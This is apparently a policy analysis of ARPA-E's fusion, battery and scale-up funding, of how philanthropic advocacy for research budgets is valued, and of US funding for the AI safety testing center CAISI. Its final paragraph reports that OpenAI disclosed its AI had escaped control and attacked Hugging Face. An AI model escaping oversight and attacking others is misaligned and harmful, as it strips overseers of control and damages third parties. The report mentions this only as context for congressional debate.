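Thea Energy's case is stronger because its main idea came out of an ARPA-E project. The company is developing a stellarator, a ring-shaped machine that normally needs twisted magnets, which are hard to make. Thea's design uses flat magnets instead, which were developed with money from a later ARPA-E program called BETHE. The company spun out of Princeton University and its federally funded plasma laboratory in 2022 and has since raised $100 million in a private round. In July 2026, Thea Energy (2026)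 announced another $20 million from ARPA-E to start producing magnets, which it also hopes to sell to other companies. Without ARPA-E, the laboratory might still have developed the magnets with other federal money, perhaps later, or it might not have developed them at all.

No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet. This is unsurprising after only twelve years, but it means that the private investment and the number of companies are weak evidence of whether the program will succeed.

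ARPA-E plans to spend another $135 million on fusion over eighteen months, according to *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (Nuclear News, 2026). That is $90 million a year, about a quarter of the agency's 2026 budget. The case for the money is weaker than in 2014, because ARPA-E looks for subjects that others neglect and fusion now has many private backers. The case is stronger for problems that all the companies share, such as making the inner wall of a reactor survive intense heat for forty years. A company that solved this alone would have trouble keeping the solution from its rivals. *ARPA-E Unveils $135M Fusion Tech Investment to Accelerate Commercialization Efforts* (Kristen Smith, 2026) lists fuels, plasma heating and power conversion among the new subjects, and some of these could also benefit several companies.

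### Solar panels and batteries

Many of ARPA-E's early awards went to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries. Chinese manufacturers then made the standard versions so cheap that new designs had trouble competing. Grist says costs fell by "hundreds of times", which overstates the drop for batteries. A typical lithium-ion system cost around $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, and even a hundredfold drop would bring that to $10. But the cost of ordinary lithium-ion batteries did fall below the target of $250 per kilowatt-hour that ARPA-E had set for its 2010 battery program.

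1366 Technologies won $4 million in ARPA-E's first round for a new way of making silicon wafers. Such a process can work as promised and still lose money if ordinary wafers become cheaper. In a hypothetical case, the new process makes a wafer for $2 when an ordinary one costs $4. If factories elsewhere then cut the price of ordinary wafers to 50 cents, the new process loses $1.50 on every wafer sold at that price. 1366 later became part of CubicPV, which in 2024 dropped plans for a large American factory for ordinary wafers after prices collapsed.

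Solar panels would almost certainly have become cheap without this award, because their price fell mainly through mass production abroad. But nobody could be sure of that in 2009, so the project may still have been a reasonable bet.

Natron Energy got further before it failed. It used ARPA-E money to develop sodium-ion batteries, which need no lithium. In 2024 it announced a $1.4 billion factory in Rocky Mount, North Carolina, but it could not find the investors it needed and shut down in 2025. Grist blames President Trump's reelection, which it says made investors less interested in electric vehicles. The low price of competing lithium-ion batteries was probably another reason. Natron ran out of money at the factory stage, so its closure does not show that the research failed, but the award did not lead to the large-scale American production the company had planned.

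Form Energy's success is harder to judge because Grist, which calls the company a success story, does not report how much storage it has installed or how much ARPA-E contributed. The company's batteries work by rusting iron and reversing the process, and can deliver power for several days. That would be useful to a grid with a lot of wind and solar power, but only if utilities buy the batteries in large amounts.

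### The gap between a prototype and a first plant

Natron and Fervo both had to get past the stage that people in energy finance call the "missing middle", the subject of an essay in a Council on Foreign Relations collection (2026). A prototype may cost a few million dollars, which a research agency or a venture capital firm can afford to lose, but a first commercial plant can cost hundreds of millions. Banks usually lend that much only for technology that has already worked at full size, and venture capital firms want higher returns than a power plant can earn.

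Suppose a first plant costs $400 million and will be worth $480 million if it works and nothing if it fails. With a 70 percent chance of success, it is worth $336 million on average, which is less than it costs, so nobody builds it. After one plant has run well, the chance of success for the next one may rise to 95 percent, which would make that plant worth $456 million on average, for an expected profit of $56 million. Someone has to accept an expected loss of $64 million on the first plant to make the later ones possible, and rivals will share the benefit.

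A committed customer can solve this problem. If a buyer agrees to pay enough that a working plant is worth $572 million, the first plant breaks even on average. DARPA can sometimes count on the Pentagon to be that buyer, but ARPA-E has no such customer and no authority to make utilities buy from its award winners.

Fervo found its own customers, signing binding contracts for more than a gigawatt of power. It had run its Nevada pilot for over two years before the banks lent it $421 million. Fervo Energy (2026) describes the loan as non-recourse, so if Cape Station fails, the lenders can claim the project but not the rest of the company. Lenders accept such terms only when they trust the plant and its buyers. The $25 million federal award for demonstration wells came too late to explain much of this, since the department had paid out only $3.3 million of it by May 2026. Tax credits for geothermal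 power also helped, though Smith does not estimate by how much.

According to the 2026 National Academies evaluation, quoted by Hiar, ARPA-E's support enables a "hand-off to funders with more resources". For many technologies, the next funder would be another Department of Energy office. The EFI Foundation's *DOE's 2025 in Review* (2026) reports that the department canceled 345 projects in 2025. A company can meet all of ARPA-E's requirements and still find no funder for the next stage.

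### SCALEUP

ARPA-E created the SCALEUP program to help its award winners cross part of this gap. After a team has shown that its technology works, the agency pays for larger tests so that investors and manufacturers can see the technology at a relevant size. ARPA-E called for applications in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024, according to the Department of Energy (2025). ITIF reported that by January 2021 the agency had awarded $70 million to ten projects chosen from 22 semifinalists. The awards ranged from $2.5 million, about the size of an ordinary ARPA-E award, to $19.9 million.

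The current version accepts applications at any time until September 2029 and offers $5 million to $20 million, according to a listing of ARPA-E's *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential (SCALEUP) Ready*. The main conditions are:

- The technology must build on an invention from an earlier ARPA-E award.
- The applicant must explain how the project will lead to a product that can be sold, and must plan for substantial manufacturing in the United States.
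- The basic research must be finished.

The applicant can be the company that won the earlier award, or one that has bought the invention or holds an exclusive license to it. This could save some good technology when the company that developed it fails. For example, a company that bought an invention Natron made with ARPA-E's money could apply to develop it further.

Recent awards have gone to different technologies. Water Power Magazine reported a $10 million award to Quidnet Energy, which stores energy by pumping water into rock under pressure. According to *DOE to award $100 million in grants amid science funding cuts* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Lithios and Deep Isolation won a combined $40 million in April 2026. Lithios extracts lithium from salty water, and Deep Isolation makes canisters for nuclear waste. Rock-Torcivia adds that the Department of Energy tends to favor teams that already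 include commercial and financial partners. This makes success more likely, but some of the money may go to companies that could have raised it elsewhere.

The 2026 evaluation committee recommended raising SCALEUP's funding from about $40 million to $120 million a year, Lowry reports, because companies at this stage have few other sources of money. The National Academies had asked the committee to judge, among other things, whether the program speeds up the path from prototype to deployment. Lowry calls the program a critical source of funding but gives no figures on what award winners have built or sold. The first winners have had more than five years, so ARPA-E should be able to publish how many have working plants, how much those plants produce, and who pays for the output.

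At $20 million each, $120 million would pay for six awards a year instead of two. An award of that size could help a company build a pilot plant or a first production line, but it would not pay for a first commercial plant. The largest award would have covered 1.4 percent of the cost of Natron's planned factory.

The committee wanted the $120 million added to the agency's existing budget. The House committee's 2027 bill would give ARPA-E $300 million in total. If SCALEUP's $120 million came out of that, 40 percent of the budget would go to older inventions. The administration's request already leaves little room for new ones. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the agency plans to continue SCALEUP but start at most two new focused programs and one open call.

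ARPA-E also may not be the right body to choose these projects. Its staff know the technology well, but they benefit when their earlier choices succeed. The rules also exclude equally good inventions that began with private money or another agency. An office that funded pilot plants for any energy technology would avoid both problems, though it would need time to learn what ARPA-E's staff already know.

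### The duty to manufacture in the United States

Companies that reach the market have to make their products largely in the United States. The rule covers any invention that a team conceives, or first puts into practice, during an ARPA-E award. The team must report the invention to the agency and, if it keeps ownership, report on its use every year for at least ten years. A company that breaks the rules can lose its rights to the invention or its access to federal money.

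The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (June 2026) examined how well ARPA-E enforces this, using 20 awards with 62 reported inventions. Auditors found no record of a site visit for nine of the awards, although the agency's policy calls for at least two a year. Staff admitted that they had not visited seven of these projects, citing reasons such as the pandemic and the 2019 government shutdown. They said they had visited the other two but had no documents to prove it. Reports on six of the inventions were missing or incomplete.

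ARPA-E also did not check the accuracy of the reports it received. Its officials replied that other federal agencies do not check the reports they receive either. A company normally starts manufacturing after its award ends, when site visits have stopped and the program director who knew the project may have left. A company that manufactures abroad could therefore hide this by reporting a false location.

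The auditors found no unreported inventions and did not show that any company had broken the manufacturing rule. They chose the 20 awards by judgment instead of at random, so the share that had no visits, 45 percent, cannot be generalized to the whole agency. ARPA-E accepted the recommendation, changed its policy on visits and promised to check more of the reports.

The findings also cast some doubt on how closely the agency supervised projects in its early years, when program directors were supposed to visit teams at least every quarter. Directors may have followed projects just as closely by video, and a visit adds little when a team is only writing software. But active management is one of the main reasons to think the ARPA model works, and the agency should be able to show that it happened.

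Better enforcement would protect only part of what taxpayers paid for. The rule binds the company that owns the invention, but it does not stop a foreign competitor from reading the published research and developing its own version. It also does not help a company that cannot afford to build a factory, as happened with Natron.

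## What a dollar of advocacy for research budgets may have bought

Governments spend far more on energy than foundations do, so a donor who changes how governments spend could achieve more than one who pays for research directly. Johannes Ackva runs the climate fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. In its *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025), he puts climate philanthropy at about 1/200th of all climate spending and advises donors to support groups that influence the rest. Whether this works depends on how much a campaign changes the chance of a larger budget, which is much harder to determine than the campaign's cost.

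### A formula and an invented case

The expected amount of public money that a campaign moves is:

increase in the chance of a budget rise × yearly size of the rise × years it lasts − spending it displaces

Displaced spending is money that Congress takes from other research to pay for an increase in the energy research budget. It matters because the appropriations committees work within a fixed total.

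Suppose donors spend $10 million campaigning for an extra $100 million a year in research funding for five years, and the campaign raises the chance that Congress agrees from 30 to 35 percent. The expected gain is 5 percent of $500 million, or $25 million. If 30 percent of the new money comes out of other research programs, the expected gain falls to $17.5 million, or $1.75 for every dollar the donors spent. If the campaign raises the chance by only 1 percentage point, the expected gain after the same deduction is $3.5 million, or 35 cents per dollar.

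Nobody can tell from the outcome which of these happened, because an increase with a 35 percent chance of passing can pass or fail, just like one with a 30 percent chance. Reliably detecting that difference of 5 percentage points would take about 1,400 similar budget decisions with a campaign and as many without one.

Donors can instead work out how much the campaign would have to raise the chance to move as much money as it cost, which in this case is 2.9 percentage points. They may find it easier to judge whether that figure is plausible than to estimate the effect from scratch, but it is still a judgment.

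Taxpayers also provide the money that a campaign moves into research, so the net gain to society is the value of the research minus its cost. If each extra research dollar brings $2 of benefits, the $17.5 million produces a net gain of $17.5 million, which exceeds the campaign's cost. At $1.40 of benefits per dollar, the net gain is only $7 million, which is less than the campaign's cost. If the research is worth less than it costs, a successful campaign does harm. The campaign that moved only 35 cents per dollar spent would still be worthwhile if each research dollar brought $5 of benefits.

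### Let's Fund's estimate of 2019

Let's Fund is a crowdfunding site that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. In 2019 it started raising money for the clean energy program that David Hart and Colin Cunliff led at ITIF, the Washington think tank. Let's Fund's *Crowdfunding for Effective Climate Policy* argues that emerging economies will produce three-quarters of emissions by 2040. Rich countries can affect those emissions by making clean technology cheaper, and each can raise its research budget without waiting for an international agreement.

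The spreadsheet *Cost-effectiveness of Clean Energy R&D policy research* gives the expected return. The $15 billion budget in the table includes demonstration. The $7.1 billion is for research and development, and Let's Fund does not list demonstration separately.

| | Pessimistic | Realistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly public budget that might grow | $7.1 billion | $11.1 billion | $15.0 billion |
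| Size of the increase | 1 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Chance that ITIF's work leads to it | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Cost of the work | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected extra research money | $0.7 million | $55 million | $750 million |
| Research money per dollar donated | $0.40 | $37 | $1,500 |

The optimistic return is about 4,200 times the pessimistic one. The size of the increase accounts for a factor of 50, the chance of success for 10, the cost for 4 and the starting budget for 2. Let's Fund labels the chance of success a "subjective input". If that chance were 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, the realistic return would fall from $37 to about 70 cents.

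Let's Fund's optimistic case is hard to believe. Half a million dollars would pay for one more analyst for three years, and Let's Fund gives this a 10 percent chance of making all the Mission Innovation countries meet their pledge to double clean energy research. It also gives the smallest grant the best chance of success, though a larger grant should buy more influence. The model overstates the return by leaving out displaced spending, but it counts only one year of extra money, so it understates the return if the increase lasts.

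On its fundraising page, *Effective Climate Policy*, Let's Fund told donors that an additional scientific publication might cost as little as $1,333 "under the most optimistic assumptions". It then told them to divide their gift by that figure to get the gift's expected impact. But expected impact is an average over good and bad cases, so it cannot be calculated from the optimistic case alone. The realistic case in the spreadsheet is about $27,000 per publication, 20 times as much.

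Readers of the 2019 announcement questioned the evidence for ITIF's influence. Let's Fund pointed to ITIF's high rank among think tanks, a book by an ITIF author and a launch event with prominent speakers, but agreed that the book was not decisive evidence. These suggest that people in Washington respect ITIF. Such respect is probably necessary for influence, but it does not show that any budget changed. Another reader accepted much of the case for research but had "no way to judge" whether the lobbying would succeed. Let's Fund also warned that other donors might have paid for the same work.

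Let's Fund and ITIF agreed that ITIF would spend the gifts only on clean energy, according to Let's Fund's *Clean Energy Innovation Policy*. Such an agreement ensures that the program receives the money, but a think tank can still move its unrestricted funds to other subjects.

### The revision of 2024

About 2,000 donors eventually gave ITIF more than $1 million. In 2019 Let's Fund had expected the think tank to help raise research budgets. In April 2024 Let's Fund estimated what the donations had achieved and argued instead that climate activists had won the large spending laws of 2021 and 2022, and that ITIF and others had shifted some of the money from subsidies for existing technology to research, development and demonstration.

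Let's Fund's middle estimate was that $42 billion of new money was open to influence and that ITIF had shifted 2 percent of it, or $840 million. Its estimates of ITIF's share ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent and averaged about 5 percent. The model's average result was half a billion tons of avoided emissions, at a fifth of a cent per ton. Let's Fund gave its donors a tenth of the credit, which raised their cost to 2 cents a ton.

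Multiplying the model's middle values gives about 63 million tons, an eighth of the average. The average is so much higher because of a few very favorable combinations of assumptions. Let's Fund also switches between tons of carbon and tons of carbon dioxide, which differ by a factor of 3.7, but the uncertainty about influence matters much more.

A reader noticed that Let's Fund had built a second version of the model in which ITIF's average share of the credit was 0.4 percent instead of 5. The reader preferred the lower figure because Let's Fund had described ITIF as one of "hundreds of key movers and shakers". If 250 groups and people each deserved 5 percent, their shares would total 1,250 percent. Shares can add up to more than 100 percent when several groups are each indispensable, but this is unlikely with hundreds of them. Let's Fund agreed that this was the weakest part of its analysis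 but said it could not rule out an influence of 10 percent. It considered both estimates roughly valid.

Another critic objected that Let's Fund had applied estimates of the benefits of research to laws that mostly paid for demonstration and deployment. The objection is fair for much of the money, since Let's Fund itself counted about $22 billion of the $42 billion in the 2021 infrastructure law as funding for demonstration plants. Let's Fund replied that it had also cited forecasts that include demonstration.

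A defender of the grant did not believe the detailed numbers but still called it a great bet, because slightly improving a single decision in laws this large would be worth many times $1 million. Shifting one ten-thousandth of $42 billion to a better use would move $4.2 million. But this reasoning assumes that the group's advice improves decisions, and it would also justify a grant to almost any group with access to Congress.

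The estimate also doesn't account for later changes to the laws. Congress has since redirected billions of dollars in infrastructure money, and in July 2025 it cut the 2022 law's support for wind and solar power. If some of the spending that ITIF influenced never happens, the benefit per dollar falls proportionally.

### Founders Pledge's models

Founders Pledge recommended two policy charities in its 2018 climate report, according to its *New research on effective climate charities*. One was the Clean Air Task Force, an American group that lobbies for low-carbon technology. In its *Climate change report* (2020), Founders Pledge favored advocacy for innovation in neglected technologies, which includes advocacy for larger research budgets.

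Its best-known estimate concerns a tax credit, not research. Founders Pledge calculated that the task force's work on 45Q, a credit for companies that store carbon dioxide, had reduced emissions at an expected cost of 11 cents per ton. A critic in the online discussion *Climate recommendations in EA* argued that the task force's support for the credit was likely to increase emissions. If the critic is right, the grant is worse the more influence the task force had, and estimating that influence more precisely would not change this. Advocacy for research budgets carries the same risk, because money for energy research can also go toward making oil and gas cheaper.

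Founders Pledge's own staff do not take such figures literally. In another discussion, *Why I'm concerned about Giving Green*, one of its researchers asked whether he believed any model of an advocacy charity and answered, "No, of course not." He builds them because doing so makes him state how a grant is supposed to work and what could go wrong. In 2021, Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* went further, recommending a move from precise cost-effectiveness estimates to confidence about which options are better than others.

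The newest model follows that advice. In Founders Pledge's *Methodological Appendix* (2025), staff multiply four numbers to compare policies that donors might try to influence:

- how much the policy would change emissions
- how close the decision is
- how far donors can affect it
- how much new donations would add to what other funders already do

Staff score the last three factors between 0 and 1. The product is a way to rank policies, not a measure of tons avoided per dollar. A computer draws 10,000 random values from each range, which shows how uncertain the staff's assumptions make the result, but not whether the assumptions are right.

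The score for closeness works like the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election. It is highest when the odds are even and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. A policy with a 5 percent chance of passing scores about a quarter as high as one with a 50 percent chance. If Congress was 95 percent likely to reject President Trump's proposals to abolish ARPA-E anyway, a dollar spent opposing them probably bought much less than a dollar spent on a closer decision. A dispute over the size of the agency's budget may have been closer, because members could compromise on any figure.

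Founders Pledge also estimates how long a policy lasts, which Let's Fund did not. It assumes that regulations and laws needing only a simple majority have a 50 percent chance of reversal every four years, and that laws needing 60 votes in the Senate have a 10 percent chance. Founders Pledge acknowledges that these figures are rough. They do not fit research money well, because Congress can redirect or shrink that money without repealing a law, as it did with the infrastructure money.

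### What funders spent

Nobody has published a full account of what the American Energy Innovation Council cost. ClimateWorks and the Bipartisan Policy Center paid for its start. The acknowledgements in its second report, *Catalyzing Ingenuity*, name only the center as host and list no donors. DeSmog's *Bipartisan Policy Center* lists $12.6 million in gifts to the center from the Hewlett Foundation over the years, and more than $1 million from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. DeSmog has not verified every gift, and the center works on many subjects besides energy.

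One grant went directly to the campaign. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *Bipartisan Policy Center* (2017), shows a one-year, $150,000 grant for work in which the center and the council would "educate decision-makers" about the Department of Energy's research programs. That wording fits the tax rules on lobbying by foundations.

The table sets this beside other known sums. The grants from 2025 are from Founders Pledge's impact report.

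| Donor | Recipient | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US philanthropists, by Let's Fund's count | Work promoting public clean energy research budgets | 2011–2015 | $115,000 a year |
| Hewlett Foundation | Bipartisan Policy Center, for work with the council | 2017–2018 | $150,000 |
| Let's Fund's donors | ITIF's clean energy program | from 2019 | more than $1 million |
| Founders Pledge | Innovation Initiative, for policy work and coordination | 2025 | $3.5 million |
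| Founders Pledge | EFI Foundation, for research on Department of Energy staff and funding | 2025 | $2 million |
| Founders Pledge | Clean Tomorrow, for a report proposing $25 billion a year by 2030 | 2025 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | DEPLOY/US, for conservative groups' innovation policy | from 2025 | $7 million |

The figure of $115,000 a year is probably far too low. ITIF's budget came to about $152,000 per employee, so that sum would not have paid for even one. Let's Fund presumably found only grants that named research budgets as their purpose and missed general support for think tanks. Let's Fund used the figure to argue that the cause was neglected, so an undercount would have made the grant look better than it was.

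Spending was much higher by 2025. That March, Breakthrough Energy, which Bill Gates founded and which Founders Pledge calls the largest funder of such advocacy, closed its policy program. Founders Pledge created the Innovation Initiative within a month. Other donors' grants may achieve more after such a large funder leaves, because they keep experienced staff together.

Philanthropies spend little on advocacy compared with the budgets they hope to influence. ARPA-E's appropriation rose by $48 million in fiscal year 2018, the year after Hewlett's grant. The grant needed to raise the chance of this one increase by only 0.3 percentage points for the expected gain in funding to equal its cost. That seems possible, but it also seems possible that the grant had no effect, since Congress had just allowed more spending of every kind.

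### How funders judge their own results

The council's first sponsors have published more about activities than about results. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC's American Energy Innovation Council Releases Recommendations* summarizes the council's 2015 report card, in which the council found a mixed record on its proposals and stagnant federal investment since 2010. This finding is credible because it was unwelcome to the council. About five years later, the center's energy director claimed in American Energy Innovation Council's *AEIC Develops New Energy Policy Recommendations to Lead America's Decarbonization Efforts* that the executives had "helped convince Republicans and Democrats" of the importance of energy innovation, but the same announcement repeated the council's main requests from 2010.

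Founders Pledge makes a more specific claim about its $1 million grant to DEPLOY/US, which coordinated eight conservative groups in defense of the Loan Programs Office, the part of the Department of Energy that lends to large energy projects. It writes that "their efforts succeeded," since Congress kept the office in its 2025 tax and spending law. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright also praised the office as lean and efficient, and his support may have been enough to save it without the campaign. The claim is stronger if Wright came to this view only after the groups approached him. The dates of his first statements about the office and his first meetings with the groups would help show whether he did.

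### Ways to trace influence

Comparing dated drafts is the easiest way to test whether a bill took a proposal from a think tank. The think tank can have been the source only if its paper came first. The council's 2010 plan fails this test for the renewal of the America COMPETES Act, which the House had already passed when the plan came out.

ITIF's record is mixed. *Energizing America* (Sivaram, Sandalow and colleagues, 2020), which Hart and Cunliff co-wrote, proposed tripling federal spending on energy innovation within five years. Let's Fund lists the Energy Act of December 2020 among the events that followed, but Congress passed it only three months after the report, and a law of that size takes longer to write. A better example is the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation, a nonprofit that supports the Department of Energy's work. ITIF published a design for such a body in May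 2020, and Congress created it in August 2022. The timing fits, and the idea is unusual enough to make coincidence less likely. The case for ITIF's influence would still fail if an earlier bill had contained the same design. The example also concerns a new institution rather than the size of the research budget.

Let's Fund counts government hires as well as papers. Varun Sivaram joined the staff of John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, in January 2021, and Cunliff moved to the Department of Energy in May. Let's Fund describes Sivaram as an ITIF fellow, though Columbia University had recruited him to work on *Energizing America*. He had also praised Hart and Cunliff on the campaign page, so his connection with them predated that project. These moves show that people connected with ITIF had access to the administration, but administrations tend to hire people whose views they already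 share, so the donors' money may have had nothing to do with the hires.

Interviews with congressional staff could indicate what an aide would have written without the think tank's help. Let's Fund's timeline relies on publications, job changes and citations, which do not show this. Interviewers should also talk to aides the think tank did not suggest, including those who turned its ideas down, because a group will naturally suggest people who are friendly to it.

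Copied text can show advocates' influence even when nobody remembers it. ITIF sent its recommendations to the House climate committee in *Response to the House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis*, dated 22 November 2019, and the committee cited several ITIF reports in June 2020. A researcher could look for passages that appear in both ITIF's submission and the committee's report but in no earlier bill. The researcher would then have to check whether those passages reached enacted laws, since a committee report provides no money. This method works better for detailed rules than for budgets, because an appropriation is mostly a number. Congress did not adopt the figures that advocates proposed for ARPA-E.

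The last test compares the energy research budget with other federal research budgets, an imperfect comparison because universities and scientific societies lobbied for those too. From 2017 to 2018, federal energy research spending grew about 9 percentage points faster than federal research commitments as a whole. On a budget of about $6.4 billion, including demonstration, that gap comes to roughly $600 million. Advocates may have caused some of it.

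Even a much better comparison could not detect effects large enough to justify the donors' spending. If advocacy caused 1 percent of that gap, it moved $6 million in a year, 40 times Hewlett's grant. Budgets of this size change by hundreds of millions of dollars for other reasons, so nobody could pick out a $6 million effect in the totals. A small grant could therefore have worked or failed whether the budget grew or stayed flat.

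A think tank could get firmer evidence on the smaller question of whether briefings change what members of Congress do. It could list 100 offices it would like to brief on a research program, brief 50 of them chosen at random, and compare how many members in each group then sponsored a bill or signed a letter requesting money. The comparison would understate the effect of the briefings because offices talk to one another, and it would not show whether a few more signatures change an appropriation.

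## Public budgets for AI safety research and who is asking for more, 2023–2026

People who want larger public budgets for AI safety are starting from far smaller sums than the energy campaigners did. The main US government office for testing advanced AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI's 2026 funding is less than 3 percent of ARPA-E's.

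CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. It tests new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, partly under voluntary agreements with the models' developers.

A test may show that a model will help an unskilled person break into a computer network, but it takes further research to find out how to train models to refuse and how to keep users from getting around the refusal. Governments pay for much of that research through grants to universities and other research groups, so CAISI's budget covers only part of public spending on AI safety.

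### What CAISI receives and what others want for it

Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts half of the loan, for a total of about $15 million for the year. CAISI will have less money once the loan runs out, and less still if it has to repay the loan from its own budget.

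The table shows the main sums under discussion.

| Amount per year | What it is | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 | In force for 2026; a stopgap law covers the start of 2027 |
| $20 million | Authorization in H.R. 9363 for 2027 to 2032 | Passed committee in June 2026; no House vote by mid-September |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | Congress has not passed a final 2027 budget |
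| $100 million | Authorization in a draft of the Great American AI Act | Its sponsors split the draft into separate bills |
| $100 million | Amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |

### The president's request for 2027

The Trump administration wants to more than double CAISI's budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of the center's existing base of $11 million. Of the increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million to research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, gives the new total as $28 million. The officials probably measured the increase from the 2026 budget, while the formal request first adjusts that budget for inflation.

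Only about $0.8 million of the new money would go to outside researchers as grants. About $5.1 million would pay for staff and benefits, and about $3 million for research contracts. Most of the rest would go to services, equipment and running costs.

Not all of the $27 million would go to safety research. The administration wants CAISI to speed up innovation, help American AI win customers abroad and assess Chinese models. The $5 million for research and evaluations, which can include tests for dangerous capabilities, is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

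NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models (the most capable ones) in 2027 with the increase and four without it. From 2029 it expects to publish twelve a year instead of five. If the increase continues for five years, it will cost about $80 million and produce 31 additional reports, or about $2.6 million each. This overstates the cost of a report because the same staff would also do other work. The number of reports is also a poor measure of their value, since one test that leads a company to fix a serious flaw may be worth more than ten that change nothing.

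The request would increase funding for AI but cut almost everything else at NIST. Quantum research would fall by 32 percent and biotechnology by 35 percent, both measured from the inflation-adjusted base. The administration also requested 31.3 percent less for the science agencies, a group that includes NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. NSF is a major funder of university computer science, so the government could spend more on testing AI while spending less on the research that would make it safer.

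### H.R. 9363 and the withdrawn $100 million

CAISI has received money for three years without a law that sets out its duties, whereas ARPA-E had a law but no money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, wants to put CAISI into law with H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for six years.

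Obernolte considered his own bill's budget too small for the duties it would give CAISI. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The $100 million is therefore an informed guess. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. If that limit stays, extra money may pay for fewer experts than its supporters hope.

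The official explanation for withdrawing the $100 million may be incomplete. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Transformer that a House rule prevents a new bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling is $20 million, the amount in the bill. They also said the rule stopped attempts at a larger increase before members could formally introduce them, which does not quite match the public account. But the Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more money and did not want the authorization to "undermine future progress on the bill", which suggests he too saw a procedural risk.

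H.R. 9363 would authorize $7 million a year less than the administration has requested for 2027. Appropriators could still provide the larger amount, but members who want to spend less could point to the lower figure. The bill's more important effect would be to put the office's duties in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close or neglect the office and might make specialists more willing to work there.

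The $100 million also appears in the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and would have it license the private organizations that audit AI companies. Part of the $100 million would presumably pay for licensing and oversight, so the figure is not directly comparable to a research budget.

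Many Democrats opposed the draft because it would also have overridden some state AI laws. Its sponsors divided it into eleven bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the bills that had passed the Science Committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. If that fails, H.R. 9363 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

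The November elections may help them, because Democrats won both chambers and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. But Trahan is now rewriting another part of the package, the FRONTIER Act on the safety of the most capable models, and may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). CAISI's funding has support in both parties and would probably pass more easily if it did not depend on the dispute over state laws.

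### The appropriations for 2027

Congress could double CAISI's budget without passing H.R. 9363, but under the House committee's bill, any increase would have to come out of NIST's other laboratory work. The bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, according to Gates and Szakal, which is 14 percent less than in 2026 and slightly below the president's request.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and $8.8 billion for NSF and mentions AI among the fields both agencies should support. It gives no separate amount for CAISI. The Senate committee's NIST total is above the $854 million the president requested but below the House committee's $1.3 billion, which includes $275 million for projects chosen by individual members.

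A larger total for NIST does not guarantee more for CAISI, since NIST also runs physics laboratories and supports manufacturers. Congress normally sets amounts for individual programs in the explanatory statement that accompanies the bill, as it did with CAISI's $10 million for 2026. The House and Senate still have to agree on both documents, and according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, negotiators have not settled the funding levels.

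### Money, staff and influence

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House Science Committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he did not name a sum. His reason was that people who can test advanced models can easily earn more at a company, and he wanted CAISI to be able to recruit them for limited "tours of duty".

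CAISI may find it difficult to recruit experienced researchers at the salaries in the budget request. NIST plans to add 34 positions, with yearly salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for the scientists and engineers among them. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. A larger budget would let CAISI hire more people, but it would not by itself let the center pay each of them more. Public service, interesting work and access to unreleased models may attract some good candidates anyway. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment work at OpenAI.

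The hearing took place the same week that OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Obernolte said the attack underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. But he had already asked for $100 million in June, so the attack cannot explain his position. It may have made other members more willing to listen.

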